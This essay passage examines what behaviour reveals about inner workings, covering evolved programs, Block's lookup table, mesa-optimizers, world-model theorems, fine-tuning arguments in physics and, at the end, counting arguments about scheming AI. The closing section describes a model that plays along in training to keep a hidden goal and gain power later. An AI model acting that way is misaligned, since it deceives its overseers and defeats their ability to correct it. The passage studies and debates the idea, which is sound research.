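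In principle, 16 mutations could have turned the ancestor into a program that performed EQU, but the 23 successful populations took between 51 and 721 steps in which offspring differed from their parents. Someone who saw only a finished program could not have reconstructed its history from the fact that it worked.

Training a neural network combines design and selection. People design the loss function and choose the data, as Lenski and colleagues chose the rewards, but nobody designs the weights. Gradient descent is far more efficient than random mutation, but it too builds on partial successes and does not plan ahead. In the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues, much of the active information came from Stockfish's labels. People put that information in, but that does not mean they had worked out how the network should use it.

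We should therefore expect training to produce a good fit between a network and its task, and that fit alone does not indicate that the network is an optimizer. The programs that performed EQU, for example, were optimized but ran no search of their own. Each population searched through millions of variants before one succeeded, but the successful program only carries out a fixed series of instructions and outputs the answer.

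Selection can also produce optimizers, though when training does so is a separate question. Natural selection has produced both flagella, which don't plan, and people, who do. Both are well adapted, so biologists can't tell which one plans from how well each works. They know a flagellum doesn't plan because they have studied how its motor turns, and they know people plan because people can describe a goal, compare ways of reaching it and change course when one fails.

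## Lookup tables and the step from good performance to inner search

A machine could in principle perform well at almost anything using only stored answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined one that holds a conversation this way. A large team of programmers lists every conversation two people could type in an hour, provided the second person always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might use whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the person answers, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

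Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* attacks the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly. The lookup-table machine it describes would respond sensibly to anything, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer had thought of every clever reply. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

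Search is an inner process by definition, whoever is right about intelligence. Block's machine searches its tape only for an entry that matches the conversation so far. It never compares possible replies by how well they would serve an objective, so it is not an optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. A table can reproduce any finite record of behaviour, so no such record proves that a search produced it. Talking for more than an hour would expose Block's machine, but the programmers could have made a table that covered any conversation length fixed in advance.

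### The size of the table

Block considered the objection that the table would be impossibly large. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations.

A smaller table would store a single reply to each thing the person might say. Only the person's 50 sentences would then multiply the possibilities, leaving (10¹⁵)⁵⁰, or 10⁷⁵⁰, replies. That is still too many to store, because after the person's sixth sentence the table would already need 10⁹⁰ different replies, and the universe has only about 10⁸⁰ particles to store them on.

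Block answered that the machine only had to be logically possible. That is enough to refute a claim about what "intelligence" means, but someone studying the inside of an actual model can use its size as evidence. A model that converses well and fits on a computer is too small to be Block's table. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues is not a table of positions either, since nearly all the puzzles it solved were absent from its training data.

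Ruling out a lookup table does not show that a system is searching. Block suggested a machine that combines a smaller set of stored conversations with tricks like those in a program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. Weizenbaum's program used about 200 lines of code to imitate a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, the program might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

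Good performance can also come from a search that happened somewhere else. Block describes a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The chess network learned from labels that Stockfish had produced by searching, so some of its skill may come from Stockfish's search. But it can't be copying moves as the man does, because it has to choose moves in positions that Stockfish never labelled.

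### Why training might favour search

Hubinger and colleagues note that a lookup table, a model that learns a separate output for every input, can never be a mesa-optimizer. They give two reasons why training might produce a mesa-optimizer when a lookup table is inadequate.

One reason is that tasks vary. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimization power. It can spend them on tuning heuristics, which it must spread over N kinds of task, or on building a search that applies x bits of its own to whichever task comes up. If building that search costs f(x) bits, each task receives

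(P − f(x))/N + x

For example, suppose P is 10,000 bits of training and each bit of search takes 100 of them to build. If training builds only a search, every task gets 100 bits. If it tunes only heuristics, each task gets 1,000 bits when there are ten kinds of task, but only 10 bits when there are a thousand. Search gives each task more bits than heuristics once there are more than 100 kinds.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its most doubtful assumption is that every kind of task needs a completely different policy. In practice, one heuristic often helps with many tasks. A chess player who has learned not to leave the queen undefended can apply that lesson in millions of positions, so training effort need not be spread nearly as thinly as the formula implies.

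Their other reason is that training tends to favour simple solutions, and a compact search can replace a complicated policy. Suppose a maze has 1,000 junctions with two ways out of each. Listing the correct turns takes 1,000 bits. If a program that can find a route through any maze takes 600 bits, it is the shorter solution, even for a model that only sees this maze. With 100 junctions, the list would be shorter, at 100 bits.

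This argument depends on which kinds of computation training favours. Trying out routes takes longer than reading from a list of turns, so Hubinger and colleagues expect that a penalty on running time would favour heuristics worked out in advance. They also conjecture that the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. A network that must answer after a fixed number of steps faces a similar constraint, although one that can save intermediate results and return to them has more room to search.

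Gradient descent must also be able to produce a search algorithm through small improvements, and a partial one may not improve performance. In experiments by Lenski and colleagues, digital organisms evolved EQU, a complex logic function, only when they were also rewarded for simpler functions. A learned search would probably need useful intermediate stages too.

Finally, a compact solution doesn't have to be a search. Keeping one hand on the left wall will get a walker out of any maze whose walls are all connected, though often by a long route. The rule is very short, and the walker never compares one route with another. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, but they thought a plain network that played chess well would plausibly have had to learn something like a tree search. DeepMind has since trained a network that plays chess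 well, but its good play can't confirm the prediction without evidence about how it chooses its moves.

### What a world model proves

An agent's performance reveals something about what the agent contains if it succeeds at a wide enough range of tasks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that such an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model of how its environment works. They define a world model as an estimate, for every state and action, of the probability of each possible next state.

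The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, in which it is possible to get from any state to any other and the probabilities never change. The agent can see which state it is in, receives a goal as an input, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. If p is the true probability of some transition, one can then recover it from the agent's choices with an error of at most

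√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose a robot can push a stiff door that opens with probability 0.3, and we want to learn that number from the robot's choices. We give it a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can step left and then push the door ten times with at most r openings, or step right and then push it ten times with more than r openings. The robot can't change the door's probability of opening, so it should choose the more likely result. The probability of at most two openings is 0.38, and of at most three it is 0.65. A perfect robot therefore steps right when r is 0, 1 or 2, and left when r is 3 or more. From where it switches, we can infer that the door opens with probability of about 0.3.

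More pushes give a finer estimate, and an imperfect robot may switch a little early or late. If δ is 0.1, the formula limits the error to about 0.07 at a depth of 101 and 0.007 at a depth of 10,001. Even if δ is 0.9, which means the robot may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, the limit at a depth of 10,001 is 0.02.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. Richens and colleagues proved that the probabilities cannot be recovered from agents that care only about the next state. These agents need to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to work.

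Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not show that an agent uses its world model to plan. We could replace the robot's workings with a table of eleven answers, "right" for r from 0 to 2 and "left" for r from 3 to 10. Anyone could still read the door's probability off the table, so the table contains that part of a world model in the theorem's sense, but it does no search. The information in the table could have come from a designer or from trial and error.

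A table could not cover every goal, however. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) calculates how quickly the number of goals grows. Even with two states, two actions and sequences of two steps, the formula gives about 2²⁵⁶ goals, or 10⁷⁷. But recovering one probability requires good choices on only a small fraction of these goals.

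Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and to environments they can't fully observe. The proof for random choices requires δ to be below one half, because an agent allowed to fail more often could choose left or right by tossing a coin and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also found that planning is unnecessary for the goals used in the proof. After the first step, an agent can wander at random and do as well as any other, because it will eventually reach the door and the goals have no deadline. It only has to work out which result is more likely. A penalty for slowness would make planning matter, but Cifuentes notes that the theorem might no longer hold.

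"World model" therefore means much less here than a picture of the world that an agent consults. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is still ambiguous, and that one can view even a policy for choosing actions as implicitly containing a world model.

The theorem also doesn't reveal what an agent wants, because the goal is one of its inputs. Richens and colleagues compare it with two familiar problems. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their method derives a world model from a policy and a goal. An observer who has only the policy can't use any of these methods, and could fit a world model and a goal even to an agent that acts at random.

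### Why any behaviour maximizes something

Some researchers have argued that advanced AI will pursue goals because it will be coherent. Suppose someone will pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for cocoa, and another to swap cocoa for tea. After three swaps they have the tea they started with and are three pence poorer. According to coherence arguments, an agent can avoid such losses only if it acts as though it were maximizing expected utility.

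Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), objected that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to exactly what the agent did and 0 to everything else. The tea drinker may value going round in circles. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about a bottle cap, which fully achieves the goal of behaving like a bottle cap.

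A goal tailored to fit the observed behavior is no better supported than the theory that Caputo had planned one exact sequence of draws. Suppose a robot in a corridor makes ten moves, each to the left or right. If each of the 1,024 possible sequences was equally likely to be its goal, its moves are no evidence that it is pursuing a goal rather than tossing a coin each time.

If we allow only two goals in advance, getting as far left or as far right as possible, and give each probability one half, then ten moves to the right have probability 1/2 on the goal hypothesis. That is 512 times their probability on the coin-tossing hypothesis. Consistency with a goal therefore becomes evidence once we restrict the goals. The ten moves still don't show that the robot searches, since a rule of always moving right would produce them too.

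*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but says it leaves out an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that there is at least a pressure toward such behaviour, because an agent that cares about outcomes and keeps wasting resources has a reason to change.

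This seems right for an agent that already cares about outcomes. But as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, so we can't infer from coherence alone that an agent cares about outcomes. Training may supply that missing premise. If engineers reward a model for results, training will tend to remove circular behaviour that achieves nothing. That is a good reason to expect goal-directed behaviour, but it rests on what the engineers reward rather than on coherence.

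### Tables of shallow circuits

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that sceptics about language models in effect regard them as real approximations of Block's machine, and that recent findings about the models' internal calculations count against this view. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) predicts from the same comparison that a language model will succeed at a task if and only if its training data contained sufficiently similar tasks. A task's rarity should then matter more for the model than for a person, and its difficulty should matter less. One test would be chess with slightly altered rules.

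The prediction is useful only if somebody decides beforehand what counts as similar to the training data. Otherwise, a defender of the lookup-table theory can explain any success by finding something like it in that data. Failure at rare tasks would not show that a model works like a lookup table, because a model that searched badly, or misrepresented the new rules when it searched, would fail too.

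*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, describes a language model as holding an enormous number of shallow circuits and using whichever ones suit the text so far. A circuit is a group of connected parts of a network that do one job, and a shallow circuit does it in few steps. On this view, training favours circuits whose outputs can serve as inputs to others.

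A defender of the picture doubts that such a model can run a general-purpose search, which seems to need a long series of calculations. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token passes on only about ten bits. Critics reply that later calculations can also use internal results from earlier positions in the text, though the model's roughly one hundred layers limit this. They add that shallow circuits can combine into complicated programs, as logic gates do, and that people also rely heavily on habit.

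One participant suggests, as a rough idea, why training might favour narrow circuits. Natural selection acts on a mutation's effects over a whole lifetime, so it can favour a general method of learning. Gradient descent adjusts each weight to improve the results on particular examples, so it may miss a general method whose benefits would appear only across many situations. This is a version of the worry that training may not be able to reach a search by small steps.

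The critics are right that a system made of shallow parts can still search. Suppose a model writes out three plans, predicts the result of each and chooses the best. If the comparison determines the choice, the model and its written notes together are searching, even if shallow circuits produced every word. Similarly, the chess program's network scored single moves, and the code around it compared them.

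### The agent structure problem

Researchers who study the foundations of agency have tried to state exactly when behaviour is good evidence of inner workings. Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, and John Wentworth later offered a bounty for progress on the question. Altair led a team working on it at a research programme in early 2024 and described the work in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. The team did not have time to find and prove a theorem.

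*Agent structure problem*, a wiki page by Altair's group, presents the "pre-formal conjecture" that a system that behaves like an agent probably has the structure of one. Altair says a system behaves like an agent when its presence steers events away from their default course and towards a specific target. The structure is harder to define, and Altair's open questions include what a planning module would look like, how it relates to search, and what exactly a heuristic is.

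Block's table is the reason the conjecture includes the word "probably". It also suggests that a theorem would need to limit the system's size, since a large enough table can match any finite behaviour. Even with a limit, "probably" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which systems are being considered and how common each kind is. Richens and colleagues could prove that capable agents contain a world model because the probabilities they wanted to recover determine which choices succeed. A similar proof for search would have to identify some behaviour that heuristics of the same size could not produce.

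## The fine-tuned constants of physics

If a designer arranged the world so that natural selection would work, the evidence should lie in the laws of nature rather than in any organism. Defenders of design have looked for it in the constants of physics, such as the strengths of the forces and the masses of particles. Physicists can measure these numbers but can't derive them from any known theory. Many physicists believe life would have been impossible if some of the constants had been slightly different. They call the constants "fine-tuned" for life, without implying that anybody tuned them.

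One example is the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* puts the outer limits for life at about 50 percent above and below the force's actual strength, relative to electromagnetism. Above that range, almost all the hydrogen would have burned in the very early universe. The entry cites a 2009 paper by MacDonald and Mullan for this upper limit. Below the range, stars would have made few or no elements heavier than hydrogen. Much smaller changes would have kept stars from making useful amounts of both carbon and oxygen.

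Some physicists think such claims are exaggerated. Fred Adams argues that the ranges that permit life are often quite wide, and that the universe could have been friendlier to life with, for example, slightly weaker gravity. Victor Stenger complained that the calculations usually change one constant at a time, although a change in one might make up for a change in another. The cosmologist Luke Barnes replied by surveying studies that vary several constants together, and concluded that the life-permitting region is probably still very small. The argument for design depends on this conclusion and also on how probable it is that the constants would fall in that region without design.

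### Design against chance

*A Reasonable Little Question* (Barnes 2020) gives a careful version of the argument, comparing how likely a life-permitting universe is under theism and under naturalism, the view that only the natural world exists. Nobody could survey every possible set of physical laws, so Barnes considers only universes that share our laws but differ in 31 constants, counting initial conditions such as the unevenness of the early universe. Naturalism gives no reason to expect particular values. Barnes therefore uses the probability distributions that physicists use when they have no information about a constant, and calculates that the probability of a life-permitting universe under naturalism is about 1 in 10¹³⁶. He argues that the probability under theism is not vanishingly small, because God would have a reason to create moral agents.

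The philosopher Michael Rota argues that even if the probability of a designer creating life were only one in a billion, life would still be 10⁻⁹/10⁻¹³⁶, or 10¹²⁷, times as probable with a designer as without one. But this argument still needs some estimate of that probability, and Sober's demand for independent evidence of the designer's aims is especially hard to meet here, since nobody has seen a universe being made. The philosopher Jan Narveson adds that theists cannot both confidently predict that God would create life and explain suffering by saying that God's purposes are mysterious.

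### What counts as narrow

The other side of the ratio has a problem too. McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001), in *Probabilities and the Fine‐Tuning Argument*, object that a narrow range of values does not by itself imply a low probability. Suppose a constant could be any positive number, and we want intervals of equal width to be equally probable. If each interval of width 1 had a probability of one in a trillion, two trillion of them would have a total probability of 2, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Any other probability above zero leads to the same problem, so every interval must have a probability of zero. But then the probabilities of all the intervals add up to zero instead of 1, so they do not form a probability distribution.

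Even if we overlook this and assign the life-permitting range a probability of zero, its width makes no difference. A constant that had to lie between 1.000 and 1.001 would be no more remarkable than one that could lie anywhere between 0.001 and 10,000,000. *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning* (Colyvan, Garfield and Priest, 2005) also argues that the universe could be fine-tuned without being improbable. If "possible" means possible under the actual laws of physics, for example, the constants could not have been different, and their actual values have a probability of 1.

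Pruss (2005), in *Fine- and coarse-tuning, normalizability, and probabilistic reasoning*, accepts that a wide range would support the inference as well as a narrow one, but denies that this is absurd. He defends the inference from "coarse-tuning" as rational, and questions the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate intervals must add up to the probability of the whole. This preserves an argument for design, but if any finite range will do, the physicists' discovery that the ranges are narrow adds nothing to it.

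Sober is not persuaded by the measure objection either. According to the Peaceful Science forum post *Does probability refute evolution?*, his book *The Design Argument* (2018) proposes a baseline that is the limit of a family of distributions. A simple family shows how this could work. Let the constant fall anywhere between 0 and L with equal probability, let w be the width of the life-permitting range, and let d be the probability that a designer would choose a value inside it. Then

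likelihood ratio = d ÷ (w/L) = dL/w

The evidence favours design whenever L is greater than w/d, however large L becomes. We can therefore tell which hypothesis the evidence favours without needing a distribution over an infinite range. We can't tell how strongly the evidence favours it, because the ratio grows without limit as L does, whether w is large or small.

A more common reply is to choose a finite range. Robin Collins would compare the life-permitting values only with those for which we can work out whether life is possible. Others set a limit where current theories are expected to break down. The result then depends on the limit. Life is possible if the strong force is between about 0.5 and 1.5 times its actual strength. If every strength up to 10 times the actual one is equally probable, that range has a probability of 10 percent. If the limit is 1,000 times, the probability is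 0.1 percent.

The probability of the permitted range also depends on how we spread probability within the limits. The cosmological constant, which describes the energy of empty space, is an example. Theoretical estimates exceed its actual value by a factor of between 10⁵⁰ and 10¹²³, but galaxies could form only if it were at most a few orders of magnitude larger than it is. Suppose "a few" means three and the constant could have been up to 10¹²⁰ times its actual value. If all values from zero to that limit are equally probable, the permitted range has a probability of 10³/10¹²⁰, or 10⁻¹¹⁷. If we instead start at the actual value and treat each further power of ten as equally probable, the probability is 3/120, or 1 in 40.

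Barnes can reply that physics sometimes favours one distribution over another. In the usual calculation, the observed cosmological constant is the sum of two enormous quantities that almost cancel. If nothing makes them cancel, we have no reason to expect their sum to be close to zero, and the first distribution is more sensible than the second. Some physicists object that the two quantities depend on how one sets up the calculation and have no separate physical meaning. Barnes's reply is still an argument about physics, which makes the cosmological constant a better case for fine-tuning than a constant whose distribution is based only on our ignorance.

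A calculation can also be correct for its baseline and still mislead. In 1734 Daniel Bernoulli considered the six known planets, whose orbits all lie within about 7 degrees of one another. Because that is roughly a thirteenth of 90 degrees, he estimated the probability of such an arrangement arising by chance as (1/13)⁵, or about 1 in 371,000. Isaac Newton had attributed the order of the solar system to God. Bernoulli was right to look for a physical cause, though the one he suggested was wrong. Planets form from a disc of material around a young star, so we should expect their orbits to lie close to one plane.

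Something similar may already have happened in cosmology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's chapter *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology* gives the early expansion speed of the universe as an example of apparent fine-tuning, because no galaxies would have formed if it had been very slightly greater. Many cosmologists now think that a brief period of extremely rapid expansion, called inflation, would have brought the universe close to the required balance from a wide range of starting conditions. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we should not expect the same for most other constants, because their values form no clear pattern that a mechanism might explain.

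### The fishing net and the firing squad

Even if we settle on a baseline and life is very improbable on it, there is another objection, which concerns how we got the evidence. The astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined someone studying sea life with a net whose holes let small fish escape. If the net holds only fish longer than ten centimetres, a catch of 50 long fish does not show that all the fish in the water are long. With a net that caught fish of every size, this catch would have a probability of 1 if all the fish were long, and 1 in 2⁵⁰ if half of them were. With Eddington's net, any catch of 50 fish consists entirely of long ones, so the probability is 1 in both cases. This is an observation selection effect, a bias caused by a method of observing that can reveal only some of the possibilities.

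Sober applied this to fine-tuning in 2003. We could not have observed constants that rule out life, because we would not have existed. He therefore added "We exist, and if we exist, the constants must be right" to the background knowledge. Given that statement, the constants are certain to permit life whether or not there is a designer, so both likelihoods are 1 and the evidence favours neither hypothesis.

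The philosopher John Leslie had already described a case in which this reasoning seems to go wrong. A prisoner faces a firing squad, hears the shots and finds that he is still alive. Suppose there are twelve marksmen, and each has an independent 1 in 100 chance of missing when trying to hit. The probability that they all miss is then 1 in 10²⁴. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. If he treats his survival as background knowledge, however, it has a probability of 1 whether or not they meant to miss, and he learns nothing from it. A spectator could conclude that the marksmen missed on purpose, and it would be strange if the prisoner could not conclude the same.

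Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2005 that Sober had counted too much as background knowledge. The selection effect is only the conditional statement "if we exist, the constants must be right". Knowing this does not make it certain that we exist, so our existence can still be more probable with a designer than without one. Likewise, the prisoner knows that he will observe his survival only if he survives, but his survival is still improbable if the marksmen were trying to kill him.

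Sober still maintains that the firing squad is different. The prisoner was alive before the shots, when it was still open whether he would survive them. We never existed at a time when it was still open whether the constants would permit life. But it is hard to see why this difference matters. Suppose a woman learns that, years before she was conceived, her mother faced a firing squad and all twelve marksmen missed. The daughter would not have existed if they had hit, and she did not exist before they fired. She still has an excellent reason to think they meant to miss.

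Kotzen, in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* (2012), proposes treating information about the process of observation as part of the evidence, and concludes that the objection from selection effects fails. In the fishing example, a fisherman who keeps casting until he has 50 fish is bound to end up with 50 long ones, as long as there are enough in the water. But if he makes a single cast around a single fish, he is certain to catch it if all the fish are long, and has an even chance if only half are. Catching a fish is then twice as probable on the hypothesis that all the fish are long, even though the net is the same. A selection effect removes the evidence when the process would have produced an observation whichever hypothesis was true. With only one universe and no designer, nothing guaranteed that there would be any observers.

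This answer requires us to ask how probable our existence was, although we already know that we exist. Bradley Monton notes that someone who did not know that the constants permitted life would have to be a strange person, one unaware of being alive. Barnes replies that we don't need to imagine such a person, because a likelihood is a relation between a hypothesis and the evidence, and scientists routinely calculate likelihoods for known facts. This seems right, since the daughter can calculate the probability that the marksmen would miss without pretending that she was never born.

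### Evidence from the laws

John Roberts and Roger White avoid the difficulty by taking the evidence to be that the laws are "stringent", meaning that they permit life only for a narrow range of constants. Physicists had to discover this, whereas we have always known that life exists. Roberts compares the discovery to seeing a dart in a blank wall and then finding, with infrared goggles, that it is in the centre of a target that was there all along. Finding the target gives us a reason to think that somebody aimed the dart, even though we already knew where it was.

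Whether the discovery favours design depends on which laws a designer would choose. Suppose that without a designer, stringent and lax laws are equally probable, and that life arises once in a thousand universes with stringent laws and in half of those with lax ones. Since we know that life exists, the probability that an undesigned universe has stringent laws is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.5) ≈ 0.002

Suppose a designer always ensures life and is equally likely to choose stringent or lenient laws. Stringent laws are then about 250 times as probable with a designer as without one. But a designer who wants life might prefer laws that make it easy. If the designer would choose stringent laws only once in a thousand times, they are half as probable with a designer as without one, and discovering that the laws are stringent counts against design.

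Weisberg makes the second point more generally. If a designer wants life, and stringent laws make life less likely, then stringent laws on their own should lower our confidence in a designer. White's derivation assumes that they don't lower it. One could suppose that the designer preferred stringent laws for some other reason and chose the constants afterwards, but we know nothing about such a designer's preferences. Dorst and Dorst (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Divine Indifference*, conclude that we should be unsure whether an ideal reasoner would treat stringent laws as evidence for design, and that this uncertainty should make us somewhat more confident in design. How much more confident depends on our views on disputed metaphysical questions.

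### Many universes

Besides a designer or a single lucky universe, another possibility is a multiverse, a vast collection of universes with different constants. If it is large and varied enough, some of its universes will almost certainly permit life, and observers can find themselves only in those.

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1987 that some versions of this inference commit what he called the inverse gambler's fallacy. Someone walks into a casino, sees a player roll five sixes with five dice, and concludes that the player has probably been rolling for a long time. This is a mistake because the probability of five sixes on this roll is 1 in 7,776 whether it is the first roll of the night or the ten-thousandth, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Hacking applied the charge only to theories in which universes follow one another in time. White extended it to other kinds of multiverse, arguing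 that the existence of other universes does not make *this* one any more likely to permit life.

P. J. McGrath replied that the visitor in Hacking's story could have walked in on any roll, whereas we could not have found ourselves in a universe without life. A better comparison is someone who waits outside and is called in only if five sixes come up. If there is one roll, the probability of being called is 1 in 7,776. If there are 10,000 rolls, it is

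1 − (7,775/7,776)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.72

The visitor is therefore about 5,600 times as likely to be called in if there are 10,000 rolls, and should conclude that there were probably many rolls.

White objected that we were not disembodied spirits waiting for a universe to suit us, and Peter Epstein answered that we were not waiting for this particular universe to suit us either. They disagree about which evidence to use. "Some universe permits life" is more probable if there are many universes, but "this universe permits life" is not. The second statement is more specific, and a common rule of reasoning requires us to use the most specific evidence we have. Epstein rejects that rule for cases of this kind, but other philosophers defend it.

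Yoaav Isaacs, John Hawthorne and Jeffrey Sanford Russell showed in 2022 that a wide class of rules for reasoning about one's own place in the world all give at least some support to a multiverse. This is a stronger reply than another casino story because it doesn't depend on which story seems most natural. Simon Friederich, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, suspects that ordinary standards of rationality may not settle the question, because fine-tuning is too unlike the cases people agree on.

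If we treat our existence as background knowledge, as Sober did, fine-tuning supports neither a designer nor a multiverse. If we treat our existence as evidence, fine-tuning may support both over a single undesigned universe, and we then have to compare them with each other. Some physicists take a multiverse seriously for reasons other than fine-tuning. Many models of inflation produce endless separate regions, and string theory allows the constants to differ between them. But such theories are very hard to test.

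### Priors without frequencies

To get a probability from a likelihood ratio, we have to combine it with the odds before the evidence. Suppose three people accept the same physics and agree that life is a million times as probable with a designer as with a single undesigned universe, and that these are the only two possibilities. The first, who began by giving a designer a probability of one in ten, should end up more than 99.99 percent confident in a designer. The second, who began at one in a million, should end up at about 50 percent, and the third, who began at one in a billion, at about 0.1 percent.

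If Barnes's figure is right, only an extraordinarily small prior for a designer could outweigh it. A multiverse changes the calculation because life is not improbable in a multiverse. Suppose a designer and a multiverse each have a prior probability of one in a thousand, and the probability of life is 0.1 with a designer, 1 with a multiverse and one in a billion with a single undesigned universe. Given that life exists, the single universe is practically ruled out, but the probability of a designer is only about 9 percent, and that of a multiverse is about 91 percent. Lowering the prior for a multiverse to one in 100,000 swaps the two figures. Making life even less probable in a single undesigned universe would hardly affect either result.

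We could get a prior for the loaded die by counting the dice in the box, and for Caputo, in principle, by finding out how often clerks cheat. No one can count how many universes have designers, so the prior for design has to come from somewhere else. Richard Swinburne argues that the God of traditional theism deserves a reasonable prior because it is a simple hypothesis. Monton suggests that defenders of design could appeal to other arguments for God's existence, such as the argument that the universe must have a cause. They can't appeal to scripture, because its existence implies that there is life, so they would be using the same evidence twice. Basing the prior for a multiverse on observations that could be made only in a universe with life raises a similar problem.

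Defenders of design could instead specify a designer who wanted life and could produce it, which would raise the likelihood to nearly 1. But the extra detail lowers the prior, as it does for the theory that Caputo planned one exact sequence of draws. Nobody has a sample of designers from which to estimate how much lower the prior should be.

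## Counting arguments about hidden goals in trained models

Researchers can train a hundred neural networks and count how many have some trait, whereas nobody can count the designers of universes. The best-known argument that advanced AI systems will have hidden goals instead compares how many goals of each kind a model could have, and concludes that training will probably produce the more numerous kind.

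Joe Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, examined the argument at length in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He calls a model a schemer if it aims for high reward in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. Suppose a model's goal is to fill the world with gold coins. It can do little toward that goal during training, and if it tried, training would probably change the goal. If the model has enough information about its situation to work this out, it has a reason to earn high reward now, so that its goal survives until it has more power.

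This definition excludes much dishonest behaviour, such as a model flattering people to get reward rather than power. Carlsmith gave what he described as a gut estimate of about 25 percent for the probability of scheming in a model that is somewhat better than people at many tasks, coherently pursues goals, understands its situation, and was trained on long and varied tasks with the standard methods of 2023.

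The counting argument concludes that, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer, because more possible schemers than non-schemers would earn a high reward. For example, if engineers reward a model for collecting gold coins within each task, a non-schemer can do well only if it values those coins, something that nearly always accompanies them, or the reward itself. A schemer can do well while valuing almost anything, as long as the goal is long-term and power would help to achieve it.

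Evan Hubinger made the same case in a talk, *How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment?* (2022), using an analogy from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he shares God's values, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever the Bible tells him, and Blaise Pascal because he is afraid of hell. There is only one way to be Jesus and a few ways to be Luther, but a Pascal can care about anything, so there are a great many possible Pascals. Hubinger expects machine learning to produce Pascals by default.

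Counting arguments about hidden goals resemble the claim that working proteins are too rare for evolution to have found them. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, says the same logic underlies the argument that almost all possible minds would be deadly to us. Developers train on human data and start from systems much like the ones they already have, so they aren't drawing minds at random. That is a good answer to an argument about all possible minds, but the argument about schemers is only about models that already earn a high reward. Selection explains why a protein or a network works, but not which of two variants we get if both work equally well.

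### The case of the overfitted networks

In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion when applied to overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. A network that has learned a general rule must give particular answers to new problems, while an overfitted network can give any answers. There are therefore far more ways to overfit than to generalise, so by this reasoning, training should produce networks that overfit.

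We can count the possible functions for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that get all 992 examples right has about 430 million digits, and one picked at random would get a new sum right about once in 20,000 tries. Yet the trained networks do generalise to new sums, so training does not pick at random from the functions that fit.

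Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which Dembski and Marks used under the name "principle of insufficient reason" to defend a uniform distribution. The probabilities it yields depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives any event a probability of one half.

Carlsmith had already raised similar doubts. He points out that if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we can't conclude that a diner there probably ate Chinese food, because he may prefer Mexican. Carlsmith relies instead on what he calls the "hazy" counting argument. Many different goals would lead to scheming, so without a good reason to think that training avoids schemers, we should take the possibility seriously. Belrose and Pope reply that a hazy argument for overfitting would have sounded just as sensible and would have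 been wrong.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Their parody refutes the inference from a bare count, but refuting one argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is that unlikely. They also need evidence that training disfavours schemers, which they give only briefly. They say, for instance, that networks behave like collections of shallow networks, which would have difficulty with the chains of reasoning that scheming requires. The addition networks are also weak evidence about scheming, since they were far too simple to scheme. Training favoured one kind of function over another in those networks, but a schemer and an honest model may compute the same function throughout training.

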